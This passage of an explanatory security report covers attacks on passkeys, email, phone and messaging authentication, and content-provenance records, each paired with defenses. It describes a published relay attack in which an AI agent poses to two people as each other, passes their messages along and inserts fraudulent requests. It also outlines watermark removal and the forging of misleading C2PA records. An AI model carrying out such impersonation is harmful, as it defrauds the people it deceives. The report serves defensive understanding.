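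The census records which sign-in methods sites offer but doesn't measure how many people use each one. Most of the sites offer passkeys alongside passwords, so attackers can easily bypass the passkey by targeting the password.

### Falling back to a password

The simplest way to attack an account protected by a passkey is to get the user to sign in with a password instead. A fake page shows Dana a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and asks for her password. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate this attack as easy. If an organization gives passkeys to all 1,000 of its employees but still lets them sign in with only a password, all 1,000 accounts remain open to phishing.

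With Dana's password, the attacker can also register a passkey on her account. Changing the password, the usual remedy, doesn't disable that passkey, so Dana will wrongly believe her account is safe. Typical signs are a password sign-in to an account that normally uses a passkey, followed by a new passkey that the owner doesn't recognize.

The remedy is to stop accepting passwords and texted codes for accounts that have a passkey, and to require an existing passkey before adding another. After a suspected theft, staff should reset the password and also check the list of registered passkeys. Requiring a passkey in addition to the password also blocks the simple version of the attack.

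A site can start by requiring passkeys only for its riskiest actions. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, Google Ads has required a passkey since July 2026 for changes such as giving another user access to an account. Advertising agencies whose staff shared one login had to set up individual accounts, which took some work but also gave them a record of who did what. Removing passwords entirely causes more trouble, because people who lose their only passkey are locked out.

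### Losing the device

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) says that passkeys remove the need to recover credentials, but it also lists losing the credentials along with the device as a drawback. A user who loses their only security key will need another way back into their account. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) notes that security chiefs and FIDO2 specialists interviewed in earlier work still had concerns about account recovery.

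If Dana can get back in by phoning the help desk, so can an attacker with a convincing story. The sign-in record would then show a recovery followed by a new passkey, as it would if she had really lost the key.

W3C's remedy is to register at least two authenticators for each account, for example a laptop and a security key that stays in a drawer. A flag in the signed data shows whether a passkey can ever sync to another device. If it can't, the site can ask for a second authenticator right away. The user needs an extra device and has to register it separately at every site.

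When someone loses all their credentials, an organization can require them to visit in person, or it can wait several days before restoring access and notify every contact on file so that the real owner can object. Neither safeguard depends on how convincing the caller is, though staff still need a reliable way to verify a visitor's identity. A wait could lock an honest employee out for most of a week, so an accounts office would need a colleague who can make payments in the meantime.

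### Stealing the session

After a successful sign-in, the server usually gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that Dana doesn't have to sign in again. Unless the site adds further protection, anyone who copies the cookie can use her account without her passkey. The fake page at examp1e.com can't get the cookie by relaying a passkey sign-in, because that sign-in never succeeds. However, malware on Dana's computer or some malicious code on the genuine site can steal it. Bhardwaj and Sastry cite earlier research that found this kind of theft still works against sites that use FIDO2.

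The theft may show up as one session active on two devices or networks without a second sign-in. This is only weak evidence, since Dana may have switched from the office network to her phone's.

A thief who steals an eight-hour session may have most of a working day to use it, and shortening sessions to 15 minutes cuts that to 15 minutes at most. But Dana would then have to sign in 32 times in an eight-hour day, and she would soon confirm without looking. It is usually better to keep ordinary sessions reasonably long and ask for a fresh passkey signature before a sensitive step, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

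A more direct fix would be to tie the session to something a thief can't copy. The first two versions of WebAuthn allowed for token binding, a technique that could tie a sign-in to a particular encrypted connection, but it is no longer expected to be used in the 2026 version.

### An infected device

Besides stealing cookies, malware can trick a victim into approving a sign-in. Berladskyy and Aßmuth summarize an attack by Mahdad and colleagues in which malware opens a hidden browser window and starts a sign-in at the real site. Meanwhile, a malicious browser extension shows the victim a look-alike page that asks them to touch their security key. The victim thinks the touch is for the visible page, but it completes the hidden sign-in.

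The signature counter sometimes reveals a copied key. If a server has recorded signature number 57 and then receives number 52, two copies of the key may be in use, but the device may also be faulty or the messages may have arrived out of order. Some authenticators always report zero, so the check doesn't work for them. The counter also can't detect malware that uses the genuine authenticator, because the count then rises normally.

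*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes showing the details of an important transaction on a second device, so that malware would have to control both devices. A computer-assisted proof supports the design, provided users check what the second display shows. If they don't, the full guarantee no longer holds, though the design still stops phishing and malware on the second device. Users therefore still have to compare details by eye, though only for a few important transactions, and they also have to carry the second device.

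A cheaper measure is to let staff make payments only from computers on which they can't install programs or browser extensions. Staff lose some flexibility, and the IT department has more work. The measure won't help if the attacker gets in through software that the department approved.

### The account that syncs the keys

Syncing makes it much easier to recover from a lost phone. But as Bicakci, Varli and colleagues (2026) point out in *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators*, users have to trust Apple, Google or Microsoft to implement syncing correctly, protect the encrypted keys and keep the service available. An attacker who takes over the syncing account and gets past its other protections could obtain passkeys for many sites at once. The warning sign is an unfamiliar device on the syncing account, but the sites may never learn about it.

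There is little evidence on how often this happens. In January 2025, *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* found no academic research on the security of synced passkeys, only industry proposals for assessing the risk.

For most people, the best protection is to secure the account that syncs their passkeys with a security key and remove weak ways of recovering that account. For administrators and people who release large payments, an organization can require device-bound passkeys and reject any passkey whose signed flags show it can sync, but it then has to manage spare keys.

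Bicakci and colleagues built an alternative in which the cloud holds only encrypted passkeys. The user unlocks them with a hardware token and a PIN, and the token's part takes only about 42 milliseconds. But the user has to carry the token, and losing it could mean losing access to every passkey. The design also assumes that malware can't read the protected memory where the program uses the unlocked keys.

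### What a successful sign-in proves

WebAuthn holds up against a perfect copy because the browser and authenticator compare the address for Dana. Software should make the comparison wherever a procedure asks people to notice a small difference, and users should not be able to override a mismatch. If Dana's browser let her continue to examp1e.com after a warning, a convincing caller would tell her the warning was a mistake.

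The signature proves less about Dana herself. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the signed flags record only that someone touched the authenticator or passed its PIN or fingerprint check. If two colleagues share a device and know the same PIN, the server can't tell which of them signed in. If Dana signs in and then approves new bank details from a forged invoice, the portal has proof that someone used her key to sign in, but no evidence that she understood the change.

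## Messages, calls and meetings: proving who is on the channel

Proving who sent an email, placed a call or joined a meeting takes an authenticated channel, and most everyday channels offer something weaker. A passkey doesn't provide this proof, because it only shows a website who is signing in.

In May 2026, Zafar and colleagues described a relay attack they call the Infinite Impostor, in which an AI agent contacts two people and poses to each as the other. In their example, Alice is letting an apartment and Bob wants to rent one. The agent copies both profiles, writes to Alice as Bob and to Bob as Alice, and passes their messages along. Alice's answers about the apartment are real, so Bob won't expose the agent however many questions he asks. The agent then adds a request of its own, such as a deposit or a copy of Bob's passport. One program can run any number of these conversations at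 once.

The paper defines this as an attack on an existing relationship, but Alice and Bob have never dealt with each other. Its other cases, in which two colleagues use a messaging platform or a supplier and a client exchange contract details, fit the definition better. Unlike strangers, people who already know each other can have an address, number or key on file from before the agent arrived to compare with the one being used.

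### Email

Suppose Dana's accounts office buys from a paving company at northpaving.example. Three checks can help her mail server judge a message that seems to come from there. All of them use DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send the company's mail. Dana's server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address, which mail programs usually hide. SPF involves no signature.
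- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature. The company's mail server signs the text and some of the headers, and Dana's server fetches the public key from DNS. A valid signature shows that a server with that domain's key handled the message and that nobody changed the signed parts afterwards.
- **DMARC** ties these checks to the From line that Dana sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the same domain as the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: deliver them anyway ("none"), treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

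A fraudster who writes the paving company's address in the From line but sends from his own server can pass SPF and DKIM for his own domain. DMARC fails because his domain doesn't match the one in the From line. If the paving company's DMARC policy is "reject," Dana's server should refuse the message. If it is "none," she may well receive it.

Many domains still lack protection against forged email. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12.8 million domains and found SPF on 56.5% of them. Among the top million, the share was 60.2%, or 79.3% of those set up to receive mail. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organizations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and another 31% had a policy of "none". Outsiders could therefore forge the addresses of the 60% that had no enforced policy. The sample covers one industry in one country, but it includes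 organizations that handle large invoices.

A valid DKIM signature doesn't cover which mailbox the message is delivered to. Postbox Services' *DKIM2* explains that a criminal can therefore resend one signed message to thousands of people with the signature intact. But an honest mailing list that adds a footer when it forwards a message breaks the signature, and the message may then fail DMARC. This gives some domain owners a reason to keep their DMARC policy at "none."

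In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (2026), Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana propose a successor to DKIM that also signs details of the message's transmission. Three independent implementations worked together in July 2026, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2026), but the protocol was not yet a standard.

### Telephone calls

Phone companies in the US and Canada sign caller ID under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. When the paving company calls Dana, its phone company creates a token with the calling number, the number called and the time. It adds one of three grades and signs the token:

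- Grade A means that the phone company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number.
- Grade B means that it knows the customer but hasn't established a right to the number.
- Grade C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.

Dana's phone company verifies the signature, and her phone may show a check mark. The signature covers the number but not the voice on the call.

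The token often doesn't arrive. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that it travels only over internet-based phone links, so a call that crosses older equipment loses it. According to research cited in *Robocalls* (2026), the scheme has failed to reduce the number of robocalls because it can't fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross an older circuit, and because robocallers have adapted. These findings concern the total volume of calls, so the scheme may still have made it harder to forge a particular phone number, such as a bank's.

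Engineers have proposed sending the token separately over the internet. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating the caller through the call's audio, which older equipment does carry.

Even with better delivery, Dana would see a check mark that is easy to misread. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an earlier test of a green "Verified Number" badge. The badge helped people decide to trust a call, but it didn't help them tell whether the caller was running a scam. A criminal can get the badge legitimately by renting a number.

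### Encrypted messaging

In an end-to-end encrypted app, only the phones at the two ends can read the messages. The phones first have to agree on a key, and an agent in the middle can interfere at that point.

A toy version uses two public numbers, 5 and 23. Alice's phone picks the secret 2, computes 5² = 25, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 2. Bob's phone picks the secret 3, computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10. Alice's phone then squares the 10 it received, and 100 leaves a remainder of 8. Bob's phone cubes the 2 it received and also gets 8. Both phones now share the key 8 without having sent it. (Real apps use numbers so large that an eavesdropper can't work backwards to the secrets.)

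Now an agent with the secret 4 sits between them. It computes 5⁴ = 625 and sends both phones the remainder, 4. Alice's phone computes 4² = 16, while Bob's computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The agent can compute both keys, so it can decrypt each message, read or change it, and encrypt it again for the other side. Neither phone shows anything wrong, but they hold different numbers, so Alice and Bob can expose the agent by comparing them.

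Signal and WhatsApp derive a 60-digit number from both people's long-term public keys. Two people who meet can check that their numbers match by comparing the digits or scanning a code from each other's screens. The software can then warn them if a key changes.

Keys also change for innocent reasons, such as a lost phone. If a clerk has 100 contacts who each get a new key every three years, she sees about 33 warnings a year, nearly all of them harmless. She will soon ignore them unless the office has a rule, such as that nobody acts on payment details after a key change until the contact has confirmed the new key in person or on a phone number already on file.

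Most people never compare keys, so they rely on the app company to hand out the right ones. Key transparency makes it easier to check that the company does. The company keeps a public log of which key belongs to which account. Bob's app checks that the key it received for Alice is in the log, and Alice's app checks that the log lists only keys she created for her account. To give Bob a false key, the company would have to either enter it in the log, where Alice's app could see it, or show the two of them different logs, which outside auditors can catch by comparing copies.

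The log can be enormous because no phone has to download it. The company hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash stands for the whole log. To prove that one entry is among a billion, it sends about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use key transparency. Key transparency shows which key goes with an account, but not whether "Alice M." on that account is the Alice Bob knows.

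### Reading a code aloud

Some encrypted calling apps replace the long number with a short code that the two people read to each other. Four characters from an alphabet of 32 give 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possible codes. One phone has to commit to its choice by sending a hash of it before seeing the other's. An agent in the middle therefore can't try one secret after another until the codes match, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them by luck.

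The weak point is the step where Alice and Bob read their numbers aloud. In the toy example, Alice's screen shows 16 and Bob's shows 18. When Bob says "eighteen," the agent has to make Alice hear "sixteen" in Bob's voice without disturbing the rest of the call. That used to take a skilled impersonator or very fast audio editing. Live voice-cloning software can now do it, and can learn Bob's voice from the first minutes of the same call. The listening studies described earlier suggest that someone who doesn't know Bob well would probably not notice.

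A longer code doesn't help, because the agent can replace whatever Bob reads. Alice and Bob can instead compare codes in person. Or they can use an app that remembers keys from earlier calls, so the agent would have to have been in the middle since their first call.

### Video meetings

In an ordinary video meeting, the faces and voices carry no digital signature. The connection to the meeting company is encrypted, but a guest who has the link can often type any name. If the organizer admits only people signed in to named accounts, everyone learns which accounts are present. Some services also offer end-to-end encryption with a code for the host to read aloud, but this check has the weakness described above.

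A relay attack on a meeting may not need a deepfake. The agent can hold one meeting with Alice and another with Bob and pass the real video between them. If Alice asks Bob to turn his head or answer a personal question, she won't detect the relay, because the real Bob responds. The agent needs fake audio or video only for the few sentences it wants to change.

### Which channels stop the relay

| Channel | Who vouches for what | Does it stop the agent? |
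|---|---|---|
| Email with DMARC set to "reject" | The sender's domain vouches for the address | Only from using the real domain; it can write from its own |
| Phone call with grade A | The caller's phone company vouches for the number | Only from faking the real number; it can call from its own |
| Encrypted chat, keys not compared | The app company vouches for the account's key | No |
| Encrypted chat, keys compared in person | Alice and Bob have checked for themselves | Yes, while they stay in that chat |
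| Video meeting open to anyone with the link | Nobody | No |
| Video meeting limited to known accounts | The account provider vouches for each account | Yes, unless the agent controls one of the accounts |

In most of these cases the agent opens its own accounts and doesn't break any cryptography. Each half of the conversation is properly encrypted and signed, with the agent at the other end. As Zafar and colleagues point out, the attack exploits people's assumption that a familiar identity means a genuine contact. But if Alice and Bob have already compared keys, Bob's app can check the contact for him. The agent then has to persuade him to leave the verified chat, perhaps with a message from an unknown account: "It's Alice, I've got a new phone." Bob should not trust the new account until Alice confirms it through the old chat or in person.

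### Callbacks, code words and second channels

Organizations can get some of the same protection from procedures that need no new software. The most useful one is to call back on a number already on file. A criminal can fake the number on an incoming call, but doing so doesn't redirect a call that Dana places herself.

A callback works only if the number comes from a record made before the request, so Dana shouldn't take it from the email signature or a voicemail. She has to dial it herself rather than accept a transfer. She should also ask the supplier to state the new bank details, because a busy person may just agree if she reads them out and asks "is that right?" The phone number on file needs as much protection as the bank details. Otherwise the fraudster will change it first, wait a month, and then send the request.

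Callbacks can fail, but easy deception weakens them less than Zafar and colleagues suggest. A criminal can trick or bribe phone-company staff into moving a supplier's number to another SIM card, then answer Dana's call in a cloned voice. But the criminal has to take over each supplier's number separately, and a better voice clone doesn't do that by itself. Some criminals would make the effort for a payment as large as those at Arup, so before a payment of that size Dana could call two people at the supplier on different numbers.

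Evidence of how often callbacks work is harder to find than evidence of losses. The FBI's fraud figures come from complaints, and an office that stops a fraud with a phone call has little reason to file a complaint. The time callbacks take is easy to estimate. An office that confirms 200 changes of bank details a year, at five minutes a call, spends about 17 hours.

A code word helps against a caller who imitates a relative in trouble. The family has to choose a word that nobody could find on social media, agree on it in person and keep it out of messages. The family also has to insist on the word when the caller is crying, which is probably the hardest part.

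A code word fails against a relay. If Bob asks an agent posing as Alice for the word, the agent asks the real Alice for it in Bob's voice. She thinks she is talking to Bob, so she gives it, and the agent passes it back to him. The same thing happens to a one-time code that someone types into a fake website. A family should replace its code word once someone has spoken it.

Moving to a second channel works better, provided the recipient chooses the channel and takes the contact details from existing records. At Arup, the employee went from messages to a video conference, but the fraudsters controlled both. The channels also need to be independent. If a thief has taken over a colleague's laptop, both the email and the chat program on it are compromised, so only a call to the colleague's phone or a walk to her desk would help confirm who is writing.

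### Hijacked accounts and look-alike names

A thief who gets into the paving company's mailbox can send messages that pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. He can also read the correspondence, answer Dana's questions and delete her replies before the company sees them. This amounts to a relay attack from inside a genuine account. Passkeys make the mailbox harder to take over, and a callback still works if Dana didn't get the company's phone number from that mailbox.

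Comparing keys doesn't necessarily reveal a hijacked messaging account either. Signal lets users link a computer to their phone by scanning a code. If a criminal tricks Alice into linking his computer, he can read her messages and send messages as her. Her safety number stays the same, because linked devices share the account's long-term key. Alice can find the criminal's computer only by checking the list of linked devices in her settings.

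A fraudster can use a look-alike domain without breaking into anything. They register north-paving.example, with a hyphen, and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly. Every check passes because the message really does come from that domain. Many mail programs make the fraud harder to notice by showing "North Paving Billing" and hiding the address.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents. A rival agent signs with its own valid key but claims to be a well-known trading agent. The signature check correctly accepts the key, but the other party's software then looks the key up in a shared registry, finds the rival's real name and rejects the claim. This works because the software relies on the registered name instead of the claimed one. An accounts program can do the same with email by checking the full address against the supplier record and marking it as unknown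 if it doesn't match, so Dana doesn't have to notice a hyphen.

### Weak email keys

Anyone who can work out a domain's private DKIM key can sign mail as that domain, and the mail will pass DMARC. *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, from the Dutch internet registry SIDN, describes how a researcher cracked a short key in less than four days using free software on a cheap rented server, then sent forged messages through several large mail services. Most of the services rejected the messages because the key was too short, but some accepted the signatures as valid.

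Other keys are weak because of a bug in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. From 2006 to 2008, the bug left only 32,768 possible keys of each type on each kind of processor, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The blogger robin (2026), in *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, scanned the top million domains and found 96 that still publish such keys, including one that belongs to a major standards organization and another that belongs to a government's healthcare department. The scan also found 18 private keys that their owners had published in DNS by mistake, and 2,508 keys shorter than 1,024 bits. These numbers are small out of a million domains, but a criminal can find the same keys by running the same scan.

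### The 1024-bit RSA findings

DKIM's rules require RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits and recommend 2,048. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and a cheaper way to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

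The forgery exploits a property of RSA that the earlier miniature example can show. With the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7, the signature on 5 is 14. The signature on 2 is 29, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128 divided by 33. Multiplying the signatures gives 14 × 29 = 406, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 33. That is also the valid signature on 2 × 5 = 10, and combining the two signatures did not require the private key. An attacker who can get a device to sign numbers of his choice can therefore combine those signatures into one the device never made. Real attacks combine billions of signatures in a much more elaborate way.

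Another group had already carried out such a forgery in September, and TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* called it practical against 1024-bit keys. In DeepMind's version, described in Antipov's Russian-language report (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, two agents repeated the forgery in 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores. This took the equivalent of 391 years on one core, down from 1,380, and most of the gain came from better code and organization rather than new mathematics. The attack also needs about four billion signatures from the target, which would take 46 days to collect at 1,000 a second. DeepMind's agents used a software stand-in for the signing device and a test problem they knew in advance.

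This forgery probably doesn't work against email signing. According to Antipov, the attack doesn't apply when the signing device hashes the message itself, and a DKIM mail server hashes each message before signing it. Although an outsider can choose the words of an email he sends through the server, he can't freely choose the number that the server signs. Some servers pass the hash to a separate device for signing. An attacker who controlled such a server could choose the number, but he could already have the server sign any fake email he liked.

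The factoring result is more of a concern for email, because factoring requires only the public key, and every DKIM public key is in DNS. DeepMind's second paper proposes doing part of the work once and reusing it for many keys. Antipov reports that this preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key directly, and each further key would then take about a thirtieth as much. Breaking one key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, so on 300,000 cores the preparation would take roughly two to three years, and each key after that three to six weeks. The thirtyfold saving comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method. A government might consider it worthwhile for a few important domains, but it is impractical for stealing an ordinary invoice payment.

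Factoring records are getting closer to 1,024 bits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. Websites abandoned 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, according to *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026), but email has been slower to do so.

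On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA didn't specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so email keys may or may not be among them. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

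Moving to a 2048-bit DKIM key is comparatively easy. The domain's owner creates a new key pair, publishes the public key in DNS, switches the mail server to the new key and deletes the old record once the last messages signed with the old key have arrived. Companies that send through an email provider may have to wait for the provider to support the longer key. Touil (2026) reports in *Resend Moves DKIM to 2048-Bit Keys; Existing Domains Need DNS* that Resend, one such provider, still signs with 1024-bit keys and plans to move to 2048-bit keys after the NSA's advisory but has given no date. Its existing customers will each have to change their DNS records once. If they leave the old record in place, anyone who later factors the old key can still sign mail in their name.

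## Photographs, recordings and documents: signed records of origin

An authenticated email can show Dana that a message came from the paving company, but not where the attached photo came from. A picture often passes through several people and programs before anyone relies on it, so a record of its origin has to travel with the file. The leading standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include news organizations, AI developers and social media platforms. The records are publicly called Content Credentials.

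The core of a Content Credential is the manifest, a signed block of data that lists where a file came from and what people or programs did to it. The standard covers photos, video, audio, and documents in formats with room for extra data, such as PDF, but plain text has nowhere to put a manifest.

### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose Lena, a newspaper photographer, takes a picture of a collapsed bridge. Her camera supports the standard, as some models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony do.

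1. The camera records the image and gathers facts about it, such as the camera model and the time. Lena can add her name but doesn't have to.
2. The camera computes a hash of the image data.
3. The camera writes the facts and the hash into a manifest and signs it with a private key. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of that key. A timestamp service can also sign the time.
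4. An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture, so the camera's hash no longer fits. Editing software that supports the standard writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the changes. It includes the camera's manifest as the record of the source picture, then signs with its own key.
5. The newspaper signs the finished version and publishes it.
6. A reader's software checks that the signature fits the manifest, that the signer's certificate leads back to a trust list, and that the hash in the manifest matches the picture.

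The trust list names the certificate authorities that the software accepts, so a forger can't use a homemade certificate in the newspaper's name. C2PA has run a certification program since 2025 and publishes an official trust list.

| What the software finds | What the reader may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid record from the camera | A device with that certificate signed exactly this image | Whether the scene was real |
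| A valid record from the editing software | The software listed a crop and a brightening | Whether it listed every change |
| A valid record from the newspaper | The newspaper signed this version | Whether the newspaper is right about what it shows |
| A valid signature from an unknown signer | Someone signed this image | Who that was |
| A record whose hash doesn't match | The image changed after signing | Whether the change matters |
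| No record | Nothing about whether the picture is genuine | Everything |

For most readers, the newspaper's signature is probably more useful than the camera's, because they know the newspaper and can judge its track record but know nothing about who was holding the camera.

### Why a missing record proves little

Lena's photo can easily lose its record without anyone acting dishonestly. Young and colleagues note that some social media sites remove the record from uploaded files, and that a screenshot does not copy it. A photo taken by a witness with an older phone would have no record in the first place.

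Suppose a news feed contains 1,000 real pictures and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid record. If 50 of the real pictures arrive with their records intact, a reader can be more confident in those 50. The other 950 real pictures and the 100 fakes have no record. A picture without a record therefore has a 9.5% chance of being fake, compared with 9.1% for any picture in the feed, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake.

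If 950 of the real pictures kept their records, only 50 real pictures would be left among the unsigned ones, and two thirds of the unsigned pictures would be fake. A reader who dismissed every unsigned picture would still be wrong about one in three. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue more generally in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a missing record is grounds for suspicion only if nearly all content carries one, which requires many different websites and programs to preserve the records.

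### Watermarks

Many AI companies mark the pictures their systems generate with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Removing the file's metadata doesn't remove the watermark, and a good one also survives compression and cropping. Susser and colleagues describe AI watermarks as the functional opposite of digital signatures. A signature should fail if someone alters the document, while a watermark should remain detectable even after considerable changes.

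A picture without a watermark may still be AI-made, because a detector can find a watermark only if the generator put one there. Anyone can run an open-source image generator on their own computer and turn off its watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

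A picture with a watermark may also be mostly real, for example if someone used an AI tool only to remove a speck of dust. An attacker who works out how a watermark is made can add it to a genuine photo. Attackers can also remove watermarks. The winning system in a 2024 competition stripped a variety of them by regenerating the pictures with an AI model, and it kept the image quality high.

Text is harder to watermark than pictures because it has fewer places to hide a pattern. Computer code is harder still because often only one next word will work. Susser and colleagues therefore suggest using watermarks mainly to estimate how much AI material a platform contains, much as health agencies test wastewater to monitor disease in a town. This could help a music service track AI-made songs, but it wouldn't tell a newspaper reader whether a reported bridge collapse really happened.

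A watermark can also help recover a lost C2PA record by holding a reference number that the verifier uses to look up a stored copy. If the hash in that copy still matches the picture, the recovered record is as reliable as the original. But a social media site that removes the record may also compress the picture, which changes its hash. The verifier then has a lead on the picture's origin but no proof that the picture is unchanged.

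### Real cameras and fake scenes

A camera can sign an accurate record of a misleading scene. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a high-quality screen, the camera model, time and hash in the record are all correct. Sony's system stores depth measurements with a photo, which can reveal that the camera was pointed at a flat screen, but not that actors staged an accident in a real street.

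An insurer that wants a photo of a dented car faces the same problem. It could ask the customer to take the picture in the insurer's app, which signs the image together with a one-time challenge. The customer can't then upload a picture made last week or one from an image generator. Phones can also report whether the app is running unmodified. But the customer could still point the phone at a screen or at someone else's dented car, so the insurer might ask for a video that shows the license plate and the dent in one continuous shot. For a large claim, sending someone to look at the car is safer.

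### Stolen keys and faulty cameras

Camera makers have had trouble protecting their signatures since before C2PA existed. In 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft extracted the keys that Canon cameras used to mark pictures as original. It published doctored photos that Canon's verification software accepted as genuine.

An attacker may be able to get a fake signed without stealing a key. In September 2025 a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III would sign a picture it hadn't taken if he brought the picture in through the multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

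Young and colleagues describe how an attacker with a stolen certificate can remove the origin record and watermark from an AI-generated picture, then sign the picture as a camera photo. Verification software accepts the picture until someone reports the theft and the trust list changes. Revoking a certificate that many cameras share can cast doubt on honest photographers' work, although a trusted timestamp from before the theft helps to distinguish genuine photos from forgeries.

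There is little evidence on what stealing a C2PA key costs. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) assumes, as part of its test design, that the attacker's budget is under $50,000.

How far a signature can be trusted depends heavily on where the key is stored. A company that signs pictures in its own data center controls both the key and the program that uses it. On an ordinary PC, the owner can alter almost any program, including the one that writes the manifest, so even a protected key may be used to sign false statements. Phones isolate programs better. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can show how secure the signing device is, but platforms haven't agreed on how to explain this to readers.

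### Records that leave things out

A signer can mislead without saying anything false by leaving out an important fact. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed how an AI-generated picture can carry both a watermark that identifies it as AI-made and a valid C2PA record that doesn't mention AI.

They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source image generator whose built-in watermark they had switched off. They then prepared each picture in seven ways, which gave 3,500 test images:

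- 500 had neither a watermark nor a record.
- 500 had a watermark only.
- 500 had a watermark and an honest record that disclosed the use of AI.
- 500 had a watermark and a misleading record that listed only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0."
- 1,500 had the same misleading record, but the researchers had first compressed the watermarked picture, cropped it or imitated a screenshot (500 of each).

The contradiction appeared in 2,000 of the 3,500 images. Creating it didn't require stealing a key or breaking a signature. The misleading record lists a different action and program name and omits the field that discloses an AI origin, which is optional under the standard.

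The researchers submitted one of the pictures to the official Content Credentials Verify website. The site identified it as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. Both times the site warned that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. They expect an attacker could avoid this warning by lightly editing an AI picture in a program with a trusted certificate, such as Photoshop, but they didn't test this.

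Their remedy is to check both marks and compare the results. The watermark has 256 bits, and the detector counts it as present if at least 192 of them (75%) match the expected pattern. Unmarked pictures matched 50.2% of the bits on average, about what chance would give. Watermarked pictures matched 99.9%, and none fell below 90%, even after cropping or the imitation screenshot. If each bit matched by chance, like a coin toss, an unmarked picture would reach 192 matches less than once in a quadrillion tries. Because the two groups were so far apart, the combined check sorted all 3,500 images correctly.

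That perfect score is little evidence of how well the check would work against a determined attacker, because the researchers knew which watermark to look for and nobody tried to remove it. If an attacker did remove it, the record would still be valid and nothing would contradict it. The test also included no real photographs. A genuine photo with a small AI retouch might be flagged in the same way, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate the picture rather than proof that it is fake.

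The study also somewhat overstates the misleading record's content by describing it as an assertion of human authorship, when the record lists an edit and gives no origin. Verification software could catch this trick without a watermark detector by displaying "origin not stated" whenever a record begins with an edit. It would still miss a signer who falsely stated that a camera took the picture.

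### Microsoft's recommendations

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a verifier might get from C2PA records, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint here is a looser kind of hash that stays the same after small changes, so it can find similar pictures but can't prove that two are identical. Only 20 combinations gave high confidence, and all 20 relied on a valid C2PA record, either in the file or recovered through a watermark, with a matching hash.

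They recommend that public verification tools show only these high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. A forensic investigator can use a possible fingerprint match as a clue, but a casual reader may take it as proof. They also recommend that:

- AI companies combine signed records with watermarks where possible.
- Social media sites keep the full record and let users download it.
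- Verification tools show which part of a picture someone edited and, when possible, a small copy of the original.
- Camera makers protect signing in secure hardware.
- C2PA update its trust lists promptly after a security incident.

The recommendations are mostly sensible, but the order of checks that Young and colleagues propose would miss the contradictions in the March study. They see no need to look for a watermark once a verifier has found a valid record with a matching hash. That works for pictures that Microsoft generates and signs in its own data centers, because Microsoft knows how they were made. For a picture from an unfamiliar signer, the verifier should check for a watermark too.

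Showing only high-confidence results also means that most genuine pictures will produce no result for years, and readers may wrongly take that as a bad sign. The Microsoft team acknowledges this problem and asks for more research on how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned pictures.

### Which legal duties apply in December 2026

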